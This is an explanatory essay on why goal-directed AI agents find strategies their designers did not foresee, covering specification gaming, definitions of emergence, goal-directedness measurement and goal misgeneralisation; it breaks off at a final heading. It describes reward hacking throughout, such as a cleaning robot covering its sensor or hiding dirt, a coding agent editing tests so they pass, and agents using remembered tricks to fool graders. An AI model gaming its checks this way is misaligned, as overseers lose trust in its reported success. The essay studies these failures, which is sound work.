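# Unanticipated strategies in goal-directed AI, and whether they are bugs

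## How a designer states a goal and an agent finds the means

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses a series of actions to bring about an outcome. The people who build or use it state the outcome, and the system works out the actions, such as which move to play in a board game, which way to turn a robot's wheels, or which file to edit to repair a program. Often these are roughly the actions a person would have picked, but sometimes the agent reaches the outcome by a route nobody involved had thought of. Some of these routes are better than anything the designers knew, while others satisfy the wording of the goal but produce something the designers did not want.

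Engineers tend to call the unwelcome results bugs. Whether they are right depends on how the system got its goal and on who, if anyone, chose the steps toward it.

### Writing the steps, or writing the objective

In a conventional program, a person writes the steps. For example, a programmer who wants a heating system to keep a room warm writes a rule that turns the boiler on below one temperature and off above another. Such programs often surprise their authors, but someone can then read the code line by line and find where the instructions differ from what the author expected.

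Most modern AI systems are made differently. A person writes down an objective, which is a measure of success that a computer can calculate, and an automatic search looks for a program that scores well on it. The program is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on many adjustable numbers. The search starts with numbers that do the job badly, measures how badly, nudges them in the direction that improves the score, and repeats. Researchers call this procedure gradient descent. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who describes the resulting programs as ones "we could never hope to write by hand".

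O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* summarises Karpathy's contrast between older software, which easily automates what a person can specify by spelling out the procedure, and newer software, which easily automates what a person can verify. For example, many people who could not write down how to recognise a traffic light in a photograph can still check whether a program has found one. Karpathy adds that the system must be able to start each attempt afresh and make many attempts, and that an automated process must be able to score every one. The scoring condition causes most of the problems described below, because an automated score may capture only part of what the person had in mind.

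The steps that such a search finds are stored in the network's weights. Nobody wrote them, and working out what they are is hard enough to be its own research field.

### A robot, a room and a dust sensor

Suppose a designer builds a cleaning robot with a dust sensor. During training, the robot earns a point whenever the sensor reads low. The designer doesn't specify where to start, how to move or what to do with the dust.

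The agent is the part of the robot's software that makes decisions. Its environment is everything it can observe and affect, including the floor, the furniture, the dust and any people who walk in. The environment also includes the robot's own wheels, brush and sensor, because the usual convention is that anything the agent cannot change at will lies outside the agent, even if it is part of the same machine. The robot's actions can therefore affect its sensor much as they can affect a chair.

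A policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. A very simple policy might fit in a table, with entries such as "if there is dust ahead, drive forward and sweep." The policies of modern agents are neural networks, which have no entries that a person could look up.

Reward is a number the agent receives after it acts, and designers use it to mark which results count as good. Reinforcement learning is training that makes actions followed by high reward more likely. The robot starts by moving more or less at random. Occasionally one of its actions is followed by a low sensor reading, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make similar actions more frequent in similar situations. A trip across the room may lead to high reward only many steps later, so the earlier steps need credit too. The procedure therefore adjusts the policy to increase total reward over a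 whole stretch of activity, even if that means less reward now in exchange for more later.

No one ever shows the robot a correct action. Designers could instead use learning from demonstrations, in which a system copies what a person did. But Rudner and Toner (2021) point out in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that this approach is limited to what people can demonstrate, and that designers often want a system to work faster than people do, on a larger scale, or in places where people cannot safely go.

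Reward acts on the robot's policy from outside, during training, and the policy takes its form from which actions preceded reward. The trained robot may contain nothing that corresponds to points, or even to dust, so it can be misleading to think of it as wanting points.

Designers leave the means open on purpose. Standard advice for training a chess program is to reward it only for winning. If the designer also rewards captures, the program may learn to collect pieces and lose the game. A designer who dictates the method also rules out any method better than the one they already know, and people use reinforcement learning partly to find methods they did not anticipate.

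### Agents built on language models

Much of the recent evidence about unexpected strategies concerns software built on language models rather than robots. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. On its own, it produces text. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on controlling such systems, describes an AI agent as a language model paired with tools, which are functions that gather information or have effects in the world, such as reading an email or making a bank transfer. A control program called the harness gives the model the task and a record of everything done so far. The model selects the next tool, the harness runs it and adds the outcome to the record, and the cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is complete.

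*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, reduces the cycle to planning, acting, observing and repeating, and does not count a system without that loop as an agent. It makes this distinction because a model in a loop can try an approach, see it fail and switch to another, whereas a model that answers once has only one chance. The person who set the task may never have considered the approach that finally works.

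The terms used for the robot apply here with little change. The environment now consists of files, websites, programs and sometimes other agents, and the policy is whatever determines the next action from the record so far. The reward is given during training. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the industry for an article for the research group Epoch AI, explain that the developer supplies a prompt that states the objective, a set of actions the model may take, and a grader that scores the attempt. The grader is typically automatic, either a set of software tests or another language model that marks the attempt against a list of criteria. The training procedure then uses the scores to reinforce what the model did in successful attempts.

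Their examples are mundane office work. In one, the model has to fix a fault in a software project, and the grader checks whether the project's tests now pass. In another, the model has to summarise revenue by region in a copy of a spreadsheet program, and the grader compares the table with a reference solution. The people they interviewed considered it most important that a high score on a training task should mean the model really did the task. Getting a grader to that standard takes many rounds of revision.

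A language-model agent therefore gets its goals from a grader during training and from requests in ordinary language during use. These requests usually have no score attached, and the model responds in whatever way its training has made likely. They also rely heavily on unstated assumptions. Someone who asks an agent to get a project's tests to pass presumably does not want it to delete the tests, but would think this too obvious to write down.

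### What the designer wants, writes and gets

Rudner and Toner distinguish three kinds of specification, using the example of a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, which is for the mug to reach its new place within a reasonable time without the mug or anything around it breaking. The design specification is what the designer actually builds in, which might be a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong spot. The revealed specification is what the robot then does in the world.

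Intent is what the designer wanted, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The specification is the reward, instructions, rules and tests that the designer wrote down. Behaviour is what the agent does.

With the cleaning robot, the intent is a clean room and, presumably, an unbroken lamp and an unharmed cat, though the designer may never have thought about the lamp or the cat. The specification is the reward for a low sensor reading. The reading is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome the designer cares about. Designers use proxies because no instrument measures whether a room is clean in the sense they intend.

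The robot could earn its reward in at least three ways:

- It could clean the room.
- It could cover the sensor.
- It could push the dust to a spot where the sensor does not point.

Cleaning the room, covering the sensor and moving the dust out of its view all produce a low reading, so they earn the same reward. A person in the doorway would see the difference at once, but the training procedure uses only the reading. All three actions satisfy the specification, but only cleaning the room satisfies the intent. A robot can also leave the room spotless and earn nothing, if a smear on the lens keeps the reading high. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whose examples include a robot that sets off a sensor without doing its task, states the general rule that the policy optimises the reward the designer implemented, whatever the designer intended.

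### The cleaning robot on paper and in simulation

Writers on AI have used cleaning machines to illustrate this for decades. Russell and Norvig (1995) warn in a footnote to their widely used textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, that "you often get what you ask for". In their example, if success is measured by the amount of dirt cleaned up, a clever agent will bring in a load of dirt every morning, clean it up quickly and score well. They add that one really wants to measure how clean the floor is, though that is harder than weighing the dirt.

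*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an imaginary office robot with roughly the reward that Russell and Norvig had recommended, one for surroundings free of messes. The paper suggests that the robot might exploit this improved measure too, by disabling its vision so that it finds no messes, covering messes with something it can't see through, or hiding from people who could tell it about new ones. Both robots were thought experiments, however, so they don't show what a real agent would do.

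Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a cleaning robot in simulation. The room is a small grid of floor cells, a few of them dirty, with a disposal bin in one. The robot can move, vacuum up the dirt where it stands, drop that dirt in the bin, or lay a rug over dirt. A simulated cheap sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty, and the reward depends on that count. Vacuuming up dirt and covering it with a rug both raise the count, but taking vacuumed dirt to the bin adds nothing. Osei separately tallied the dirt that reached the bin but did not use that tally as a reward.

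Osei first wrote two policies by hand, one that always hides dirt and one that always delivers it to the bin. Their sensor scores were almost identical. Osei then trained a neural network on the sensor's reward, with small extra rewards that drew it toward the nearest dirt and, once it was carrying some, toward the bin. The network's final policy came close to the best possible sensor score but never put any dirt in the bin.

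The network learned concealment even though nothing in the training procedure pointed toward it. But Osei had foreseen the strategy, and had deliberately put the rug in the room to create a gap between the sensor reading and the truth. The experiment also used a single fixed layout. Real designers are in a worse position because they do not know in advance which object will create such a gap.

Because of the second tally, Osei could also say with confidence that the robot had failed. A case in *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) is harder to judge. Researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it according to the height of the red block's underside. The arm flipped the red block over. Krakovna and colleagues argue that this is a good sign for somebody developing learning algorithms, since the algorithm found a new way to achieve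 its objective, but a problem for somebody who needs the blocks stacked. They blame the way the designers specified the task rather than the algorithm. They place the flipped block on the same spectrum as the unexpected solutions that people admire, and concede that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them."

Imagine, finally, that the cleaning robot learns to stir up dust just as the ventilation comes on, so that the filter removes it. The sensor reads low and the room is clean. The robot's designers had not considered the ventilation, and the same training could as easily have taught the robot to cover the sensor. When an agent succeeds in a way nobody considered, what has happened, and has anything gone wrong?

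## What "emergent" means when said of an agent's strategy

Researchers often call behaviour like the robot's use of the ventilation "emergent". The word has several senses, and some of them apply whether or not anyone foresaw the behaviour. An argument about whether unforeseen behaviour is a bug needs a sense in which foresight matters, and a way to tell a strategy from a lucky accident.

### A test built on surprise

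The problem came up early in artificial life, a field that builds lifelike systems in software and robots. In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (1999), Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère complained that their colleagues used the word too freely. They remarked that a programmer whose bank accounting program does something odd expects to work late debugging it, while an artificial-life researcher whose simulated creatures do something odd may record it as "emergent behavior" and never look for the cause.

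They proposed that a system should earn the label only if it meets three conditions:

- Design: the designer built the system by describing local interactions between its components, in a language they call L1.
- Observation: an observer who knows the design fully describes what the whole system does over time, in a language they call L2.
- Surprise: L1 and L2 are distinct, and the causal link between them is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

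"Language" here means a vocabulary for describing things. Langton's ant, a simulated insect on a grid of black and white cells, is one of their examples. In L1, the ant moves forward one cell, then paints a black cell white and turns left, or paints a white cell black and turns right. After thousands of moves, it starts to build a "highway", a repeating strip that extends across the grid indefinitely. No rule mentions highways, so the word belongs to L2. A person can know the rules and still not see why they produce a highway, so the ant passes the test.

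A wall-following robot fails the test for emergence. The robot has two built-in behaviours, avoiding obstacles and seeking walls, which together make it travel alongside a wall. Its builder had called this emergent because nothing in the robot senses or uses its distance from the wall. Ronald and colleagues accept that "wall following" is new vocabulary, but they think anyone who knows about the two behaviours can readily work out the result.

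Their third condition depends on how hard the observer has to work to connect the two descriptions, because, as they point out, people are easily surprised. A system can therefore lose the label without changing. In 1987, simulated birds that followed three steering rules astonished people by flocking, parting around obstacles and reuniting. By the time of the 1999 paper, computer animators used the technique so widely that Ronald and colleagues thought the birds might no longer meet the condition.

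### Expected and unexpected surprises

Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, applied the test to engineering and distinguished three grades of surprise. They call the lowest "unsurprise" and illustrate it with a cart that delivers mail around an office by following painted lines. The client asks, in L2, that the cart visit certain areas at least once per round, never get stuck, and leave people room to pass. The engineer turns these requests into an L1 design, the layout of the lines. The engineer can predict the cart's behavior from geometry and experience with similar carts, so nothing it does should be surprising.

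The same client then orders a robot to clear litter from the floors at night. This time the engineer uses artificial evolution, a search that generates many candidate controllers and keeps varying the ones that score best. The robot clears 72% of the litter it finds. The client is delighted, and the engineer is privately amazed by the robot's strange paths but cannot explain them in terms of sensors and motors. Ronald and Sipper call this "unsurprising surprise", because the engineer expected the search to produce something that worked and that nobody could fully explain.

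They also remark that engineers usually specify the fitness function, the score that the search tries to raise, in L2 terms. This explains much of the difference between the litter robot and the mail cart. The cart's engineer translated the client's L2 wishes into L1 and could check every step, while the robot's engineer wrote an L2 measure of success and left the translation to the search. Reward in reinforcement learning is usually specified in L2 terms too. Osei's sensor score specified how the floor should look, but not whether to reach that state with a vacuum or a rug.

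The highest grade is "surprising surprise", in which the observer is completely taken aback. In *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, Ronald and Sipper imagine a neural network that recognises 98.5% of faces in the laboratory but only 2.3% on its first day at the door of city hall. The engineer eventually traces the failure to the lighting, but still cannot explain it in terms of neurons and weights. They conclude that surprising surprises in engineering are almost always nasty. Some since then have been welcome, such as move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo in a 2016 match.

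The grades are useful because a designer can fail to foresee either the details of an agent's strategy or the kind of strategy it uses. Someone who trains a cleaning robot may not know why it drives in loops, but they expected it to drive around and pick up dust. If it lays rugs over the dust instead, they failed to foresee even the kind of strategy. Only the rugs are an interesting case of an unanticipated strategy, because if odd loops counted too, almost everything a neural network does would qualify.

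### A definition that leaves the observer out

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines the term without mentioning surprise. In a system made of small parts, a rule called the microdynamic determines how the parts' states change. A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the microdynamic and the external conditions, but only by simulation, which means running the rule forward step by step.

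Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell survives only if two or three were. One starting pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, grows wildly, scattering debris and ejecting small moving patterns. As far as anyone knew when Bedau wrote, the only way to find out whether it would grow forever was to run it. After 1,103 steps it settles into a stable state that fits in a region of 51 by 109 cells. That final limit on its size is weakly emergent, even though the rule and the starting pattern completely determine it.

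Bedau maintains that this is a fact about the system and does not depend on human limitations. An ideal calculator would still have to simulate the system, only much faster than people can. Some philosophers doubt that the definition is independent of the observer. Weak emergence is defined by what can and cannot be derived, and *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports Wilson's 2013 objection that it therefore concerns knowledge.

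Even if Bedau is right, weak emergence is a poor guide to which of an agent's strategies its designer failed to foresee. People could probably derive few of a trained neural network's large-scale behaviours in a complicated environment without running it. Sweeping the floor and hiding the dirt would then both be weakly emergent. A behaviour also stays weakly emergent after a developer learns of it, for example by seeing the robot lay a rug over the dirt in a test room.

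### Whose ignorance counts

In *Engineering Emergence* (2006), Stepney, Polack and Turner object to the surprise condition, arguing that a scientific property "cannot depend on the ignorance of an observer". Their example is the glider, a pattern of five live cells that moves diagonally across the Game of Life. If emergence requires surprise, a glider is emergent only the first time a person sees one, and only if nobody has told them to expect it. They would replace surprise with novelty, meaning that the high-level description uses concepts that the low-level description lacks.

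Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, make a similar complaint about current AI research. In the sciences of complex systems, they write, emergence means at least that a system has reorganised so that a new and often shorter description predicts its future, whether or not the reorganisation surprised anybody. Fluid dynamics, for example, describes water well without following each molecule.

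This objection seems correct about what kind of thing a glider is. But the novelty criterion covers many properties that nobody would call unforeseen. Stepney and colleagues list the memory of a computer's RAM as an emergent property, for example, and it emerges from logic gates that engineers connect in loops precisely to get memory.

Answering questions about design and responsibility requires saying what people knew. When an accident investigator asks whether a manufacturer knew that its brakes could fail, the question is about the manufacturer's state of mind, and it has a factual answer. Ronald and Sipper had this sort of question in mind. They note that surprising behaviour in a product can lead to expensive liability suits, giving anti-lock brakes as an example, and suggest that any technology that passes the emergence test should have its testing strictly reviewed before launch. Well-understood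 engineering needs less testing because a theory predicts what will happen in the cases nobody tried.

This view also makes the fading of the label "emergent" seem less like a defect. Once a trick for earning reward without doing the task is widely known, designers have less excuse for leaving it open.

Surprise is a feeling, so a designer could claim it without having felt it. A record of what the designer expected would help. Ronald and colleagues mention a version of their test in which researchers document their expectations before they run the system. For an AI agent, the relevant record would include the code, any demonstrations, the design documents and the list of failures the developers tested for. Such a record will be incomplete, but other people can check it.

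### When behaviour counts as a strategy

An agent can do something unforeseen without having a strategy. For example, a robot might earn a point by accidentally dropping its brush onto the sensor. In this report, a strategy is a pattern of actions that serves an outcome and adjusts when obstacles change. If someone moves the sensor, covering it is a strategy if the robot goes and covers it in its new place, but a habit if the robot keeps dropping its brush where the sensor used to be.

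This requires more evidence than a single recorded success, but it doesn't require the robot to be conscious or to have desires. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) tests whether language-model agents take unrequested steps that would help with a task. It cautions that observing such a step doesn't show that the model took it because it judged it useful. The model may have misunderstood its instructions, reacted to their wording, or repeated an association from training.

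Researchers have begun to measure how far language models direct their behaviour toward goals. The difficulty is to separate a model that cannot do a task from one that does not apply itself. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare a model's results with what it could have achieved by fully using the abilities it has:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual} - \text{random}}{\text{best possible with the same abilities} - \text{random}}$$

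Each term is an average score on the task, and "random" is the score from actions chosen by chance. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. If random choices average 15 centimetres, full use of the model's measuring ability would average 18, and the model's towers average 17, then its goal-directedness is two thirds. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the ability it has.

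Everitt and colleagues estimated the best possible score by testing each ability separately, such as measuring a block with a noisy instrument, and then simulating an agent that made full use of all of them. Most of the models they tested in March and April 2025 scored below this estimate. A typical mistake was measuring the blocks too few times when measuring was only part of a larger task. Those models are well out of date, so we can infer little about current agents from their scores, but the method still applies.

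Some of Everitt and colleagues' tasks included obstacles. In one, the environment replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant encyclopedia text. In another, a tower collapsed once it reached a certain height, and the model could give up or rebuild. Rebuilding shows persistence, which is related to having a strategy but isn't quite the same. They warn that a language model can fall into a loop and repeat an action, so counting repetitions does not distinguish habit from deliberate effort.

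Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, came closer to the test needed here because they removed an obstacle. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through small mazes to a goal square. In some mazes a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to fetch a key, which it did, reaching the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of the moves that did not follow a best route went toward the key.

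Fetching the key in the first set of mazes looks mostly like a strategy, since the model usually stopped doing so when the key served no purpose. But the model also tended to collect keys regardless of the door. In another maze with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key, it collected the key 67% of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than in a matching maze without the key. The same action can evidently be partly strategic and partly habitual, and an observer who had seen only the mazes with doors would have missed the habit.

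Changing a single obstacle is also a fairly weak test. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, describes a protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari that draws on American case law about intent. The protocol rates a system on whether it keeps a stable goal, predicts the consequences of its actions, acts without prompting, stays committed over time and reasons consistently. A system that only reacts scores zero for purpose. These ratings would help with borderline cases, but a strategy, as the word is used here, needs only the link to an outcome and the adjustment.

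### A working definition and some hard cases

An emergent strategy is one that serves the objective but that the designer did not program, demonstrate or derive in advance. The objective here is the one in the specification, so covering a dust sensor can qualify even though it defeats the designer's intent. A designer who worked out the kind of route the agent would take has derived the strategy in advance, even without knowing each turn. This definition keeps the surprise condition of Ronald and colleagues but ties it to what the designer did and knew. It also requires the behaviour to be a strategy.

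This sense of "emergent" excludes Osei's rug-laying robot, because Osei had foreseen the trick. The same behaviour would be an emergent strategy in a household robot whose maker had not foreseen it.

A glider in the Game of Life is not an emergent strategy, because it serves no objective and does not steer around a block of living cells in its path. If a person used gliders to build something, the strategy would be the person's. Gliders only partly fit Bedau's definition of emergence, which covers behavior that can be derived only by simulation. For most random starting patterns, nobody can tell without a simulation whether a glider will appear, but a lone glider's continued motion is predictable without one.

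If a program crashes during a test and the grader counts the missing output as a pass, the crash is an accident. It served the objective once, by luck, and the program won't try to crash another way if the fault that caused it disappears. But if the same thing happens during reinforcement learning, the training procedure may make crashes more common, and later versions of the policy may produce them under varied conditions. An accident can thus become a strategy during training, and there may be no particular moment when it does.

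The hardest case is an exploit that a language model read about. Training text includes many descriptions of how people have cheated on tests or fooled automatic graders, and an agent may use one of these tricks on a task whose designer never considered it. Such an exploit is emergent if it is a strategy at all, because the definition concerns the designer's foresight and does not require originality. Although the training text demonstrated the trick, the designer did not choose that passage as a lesson and very likely never read it. The caution in *Instrumental Choices* applies here, because a model may reproduce a remembered trick out of association. To check, one would block the trick and see whether the model looks for another way to the same result.

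One drawback of this verdict is that it groups a copied trick with a real invention, though the two reveal quite different things about the agent's abilities. The verdict is also harder to defend if the developer deliberately trained the model on a catalogue of exploits, because the developer has then demonstrated them, even if the person who later set the task didn't know. When several people shape an agent, a strategy can be familiar to one and unforeseen by another, so it helps to specify who didn't foresee it.

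### Emergent abilities of large models

In research on language models, however, "emergent" most often describes an ability that smaller models lack and larger models have. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) uses this definition and focuses on abilities that appear too suddenly to predict by extrapolating from small models. Three-digit addition is a standard example. Krakauer and colleagues recount that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

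Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability *p*, and the test gives credit only if all five digits are right. If the digits are independent, the score is *p* to the fifth power. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score goes from 3% to 33% to 77%, so it shoots up even though the model improves steadily. When they rescored the same arithmetic answers by how many digits were wrong, the jump became a smooth improvement. They also found that two all-or-nothing scoring methods accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests.

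More recent work suggests that neither side was entirely right. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) summarises findings by Du and colleagues that some abilities appear only once a model's error at predicting text falls below a threshold, and that smoother scoring does not remove the threshold. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random starting point. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could handle longer sums than those in training and one that could not. The two groups remained distinct under a continuous measure of error. The chance that a model would land in the successful group rose gradually with size.

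Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause of emergent abilities inside language models. These models contain attention heads, components that determine which earlier words affect the next one. In simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the ability appeared abruptly, at different times in different training runs, and it coincided with certain heads learning which earlier words to use. When the researchers copied the learned attention patterns into a version of the model from just before the jump, they recovered most of the ability.

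So some jumps come from the scoring, and others are real changes in an individual model that depend partly on luck for their timing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested, but the outcome of that dispute makes little difference to emergent strategies. A strategy is what a model does with its abilities to pursue an objective. A coding agent may have been able to edit files for years before it first edits a test to make the test pass. None of its abilities has jumped, and even with a perfect forecast of them, its designer would not have known which ones it would use. New abilities do, however, give an agent more strategies to choose from.

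### Emergent misalignment and goal misgeneralisation

"Emergent misalignment" means a change in a model's general conduct after narrow training, as when a model trained on reward hacks starts misbehaving in other ways. The developers don't foresee this spread, though the misconduct itself may be familiar, such as lying. The resulting behaviour need not serve any objective they set.

Goal misgeneralisation is easier to confuse with an emergent strategy. It occurs when an agent learns a goal that matched the intended one during training, then competently pursues the learned goal in new conditions where the two differ. Suppose a cleaning robot trains only in rooms where dust collects under the window. Sweeping up the dust and sweeping under the window earn the same reward in those rooms. In a house where the dust is in the hallway, the robot may steer neatly around the furniture to the window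 and sweep a patch of floor that is already clean.

The designer of this robot specified the right objective. The robot would earn little reward in the new house if anyone were still calculating it, whereas a robot that covers its sensor keeps earning full reward. The designer failed to foresee the means in the sensor case and the end that the robot would pursue in the window case. The robot in the window case may well have a strategy, since it adjusts its path when someone moves a chair, but that strategy does not serve the specified objective.

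To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to move the goal as well as the obstacles. Arghal and colleagues swapped the model's starting square with the goal square, and also rotated and reflected the mazes. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance, which suggests that it was heading for the goal rather than a particular corner. Its tendency to go for useless keys is still a reason for some caution, because a model can pass every test that moves the goal and yet go towards an object that merely looks like part of a task.

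## Why search and learning find what designers do not foresee

A search can find a strategy that its designer never considered, even though every step follows the designer's instructions. People argued about whether this was possible long before anyone trained a modern neural network.

### Can a machine surprise its maker?

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but not built. In one note, reprinted in *Ada Lovelace* (2012), she warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In a longer extract in Libarynth's *the analytical engine*, she also predicted an indirect benefit, that arranging mathematical formulas to suit the engine would show many subjects in a new light.

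Turing (1950) answered a variant of Lovelace's objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise, by writing, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He blamed his own hurried and careless calculations. But he also thought the objection relied on an assumption that philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone to make, that anyone who has a fact in mind also has all its consequences in mind. Someone can know every rule of chess, for example, and not know how to reply to a particular opening.

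Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that learned to play checkers. It looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach by adding up features of the board, such as which side had more pieces, each multiplied by a weight. Samuel supplied the rules, an indication of what counted as progress, and an incomplete list of features that might matter. The program learned most of the weights by playing. In 1959 Samuel reported that a computer could learn in eight or ten hours to play better checkers than the person who had programmed it.

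The mathematician Norbert Wiener thought that programs like this one refuted Lovelace's view. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that machines can outgrow some of their designers' limitations, which makes them useful but also potentially dangerous. He compared them to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as a payment from the factory where a machine has just killed his son. Wiener imagined a learning machine that controlled weapons and had trained on a war game. If the game's rules for victory didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the country's survival to win on points. It might also act too fast for anyone to intervene.

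Samuel answered Wiener four months later in the same journal, *Science*. In a passage that appears in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from those by the programmer's rules. He still disagreed with Wiener much later. A letter filed with his comments on *The Future of Automatic Machinery* mentions Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

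Samuel was right that the explanation does not require the machine to have a will of its own. In his checkers program, for example, he fixed one thing by hand, that having more pieces than the opponent is good. He noted that if he had reversed the sign of that term, the program would have played to lose its pieces, and learning would only have made it better at losing them. But this also supports Wiener, since nothing in the program would have corrected the mistake.

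Samuel's reply does not adequately address foresight. As Turing pointed out, a move can follow from the programmer's rules without the programmer knowing that it does. Lovelace's remark is true of programs in which the programmer writes out the steps. Samuel did not know how to order a computer to play better checkers than he could, but he knew how to order it to look for a way.

### The argument, with numbers

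Wiener's worry can be turned into a short argument:

1. The designer states an outcome and leaves the steps open.
2. The possible courses of action far outnumber those that anyone can examine.
3. The search selects among them by score alone.

If all three are true, the course that the search selects will usually be one that nobody examined.

The first premise describes how designers train agents. Samuel's estimate for checkers illustrates the second. He calculated that exploring every possible path through a game would involve about 10<sup>40</sup> choices of moves, which would take 10<sup>21</sup> centuries at three choices per nanosecond. Checkers has only 32 playable squares and about a page of rules, and an agent that can write programs and browse the web has many more options.

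Suppose that a task allows a million strategies and that the designer has examined a thousand of them. Suppose also that the designer's choice had nothing to do with how well the strategies score. Then the best strategy is equally likely to be any of the million, so there is a 99.9% chance that the designer has not examined it. Studying the thousand more carefully would not change this figure.

That calculation concerns where the best strategy lies, and a real search may never get there. Suppose that a particular strategy turns up by chance once in 100,000 tries. If the tries are independent, the probability of finding it at least once in *n* tries is

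$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{n}$$

If each try independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a strategy the designers did not foresee, the probability of finding at least one is about 1% in 1,000 tries, 63% in 100,000, and 99.995% in a million. A team could therefore see nothing odd in a small search, then almost certainly find an unforeseen strategy in a search a thousand times larger with the same task and reward.

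Reinforcement learning differs from this model because each reward changes what the agent tries next, so a single lucky discovery can be enough. But some strategies earn no reward until the end of a long run of steps. If a strategy takes ten such steps and the agent has a one in ten chance of picking each correctly, the agent will find it by chance once in ten billion tries on average.

More capable agents also make better guesses. If an agent's knowledge of software makes it a hundred times more likely to try the strategy in the first example, it will try that strategy once in 1,000 attempts rather than once in 100,000. A search of 1,000 attempts then has a 63% chance of finding the strategy instead of 1%. So a better model can surprise its designer in new ways without a longer search.

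### Where the premises fail

The 99.9% figure assumes that designers choose which strategies to examine at random, which is plainly false. A chess coach who lists a few replies to an opening will usually include good ones. But even if expertise made the best strategy in this example a hundred times more likely to be on the designer's list than chance would, the list would still miss it nine times in ten.

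A better objection is that the calculation counts individual strategies, when a designer needs to foresee only the kind of strategy and not its details. A million strategies might fall into only twenty kinds. If the designer has considered fifteen of those, and the best strategy is equally likely to be of any kind, it has a one in four chance of being a kind the designer did not foresee. Nobody knows how to count the kinds of strategy that a realistic task allows, so the 99.9% should not be read as an estimate for any real system.

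Designers may also overlook strategies they would dislike. Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes someone who thinks "produce smiles" would be a good goal for an AI. They picture the AI making people happy, not giving them regular doses of heroin or turning all available matter into microscopic smiley faces, though either would produce more smiles. The entry suggests that this is because people automatically search for options they would like. If this psychological conjecture is right, designers will tend to think of strategies that serve their intent and miss those that serve only the score, which are the ones they most need to know about.

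Unlike lists, constraints and theory can rule out whole classes of strategy at once. Wiener noted that a tic-tac-toe player can consider every possibility and prepare a defence against the best play. Even a perfect program cannot surprise a player who has done this. Similarly, if Osei had left the rug out of the simulated room, no amount of training could have produced a robot that hid dirt under a rug. Osei would not have needed to think of every place the robot might lay the rug.

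This defeats the argument when a task is small and closed, or when a limit really does make a class of strategy impossible. It doesn't help much when an agent works among files, websites, other programs and people, because nobody has a complete theory of what an agent can do with them. Even a proof about a robot's movements holds only if its assumptions about the floor are correct.

The third premise is too strong as well. No training procedure compares every strategy and takes the best. Gradient descent starts somewhere and makes small improvements, so it may settle on an ordinary solution that lies close by. Developers of language models often hold the search back on purpose. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the standard way of training a model on human preferences, which maximises

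$$\text{expected reward} - \beta \times \text{distance from a reference model}$$

The reference model is typically the same model before this stage of training, and the distance measures how much training has changed the probabilities of its answers. A large β keeps the model close to its earlier behavior, which it learned mainly from human writing, so it may never reach a strange strategy that would have scored better. A small β gives the reward more influence.

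The argument supports the claim that agents become more likely to do something unforeseen as the environment gets more open, as the search gets stronger, and as the designer relies more on a list of examples than on limits or theory. It does not show that they usually will, because on many tasks the obvious approach works and the search finds it first.

### Predicting the result but not the moves

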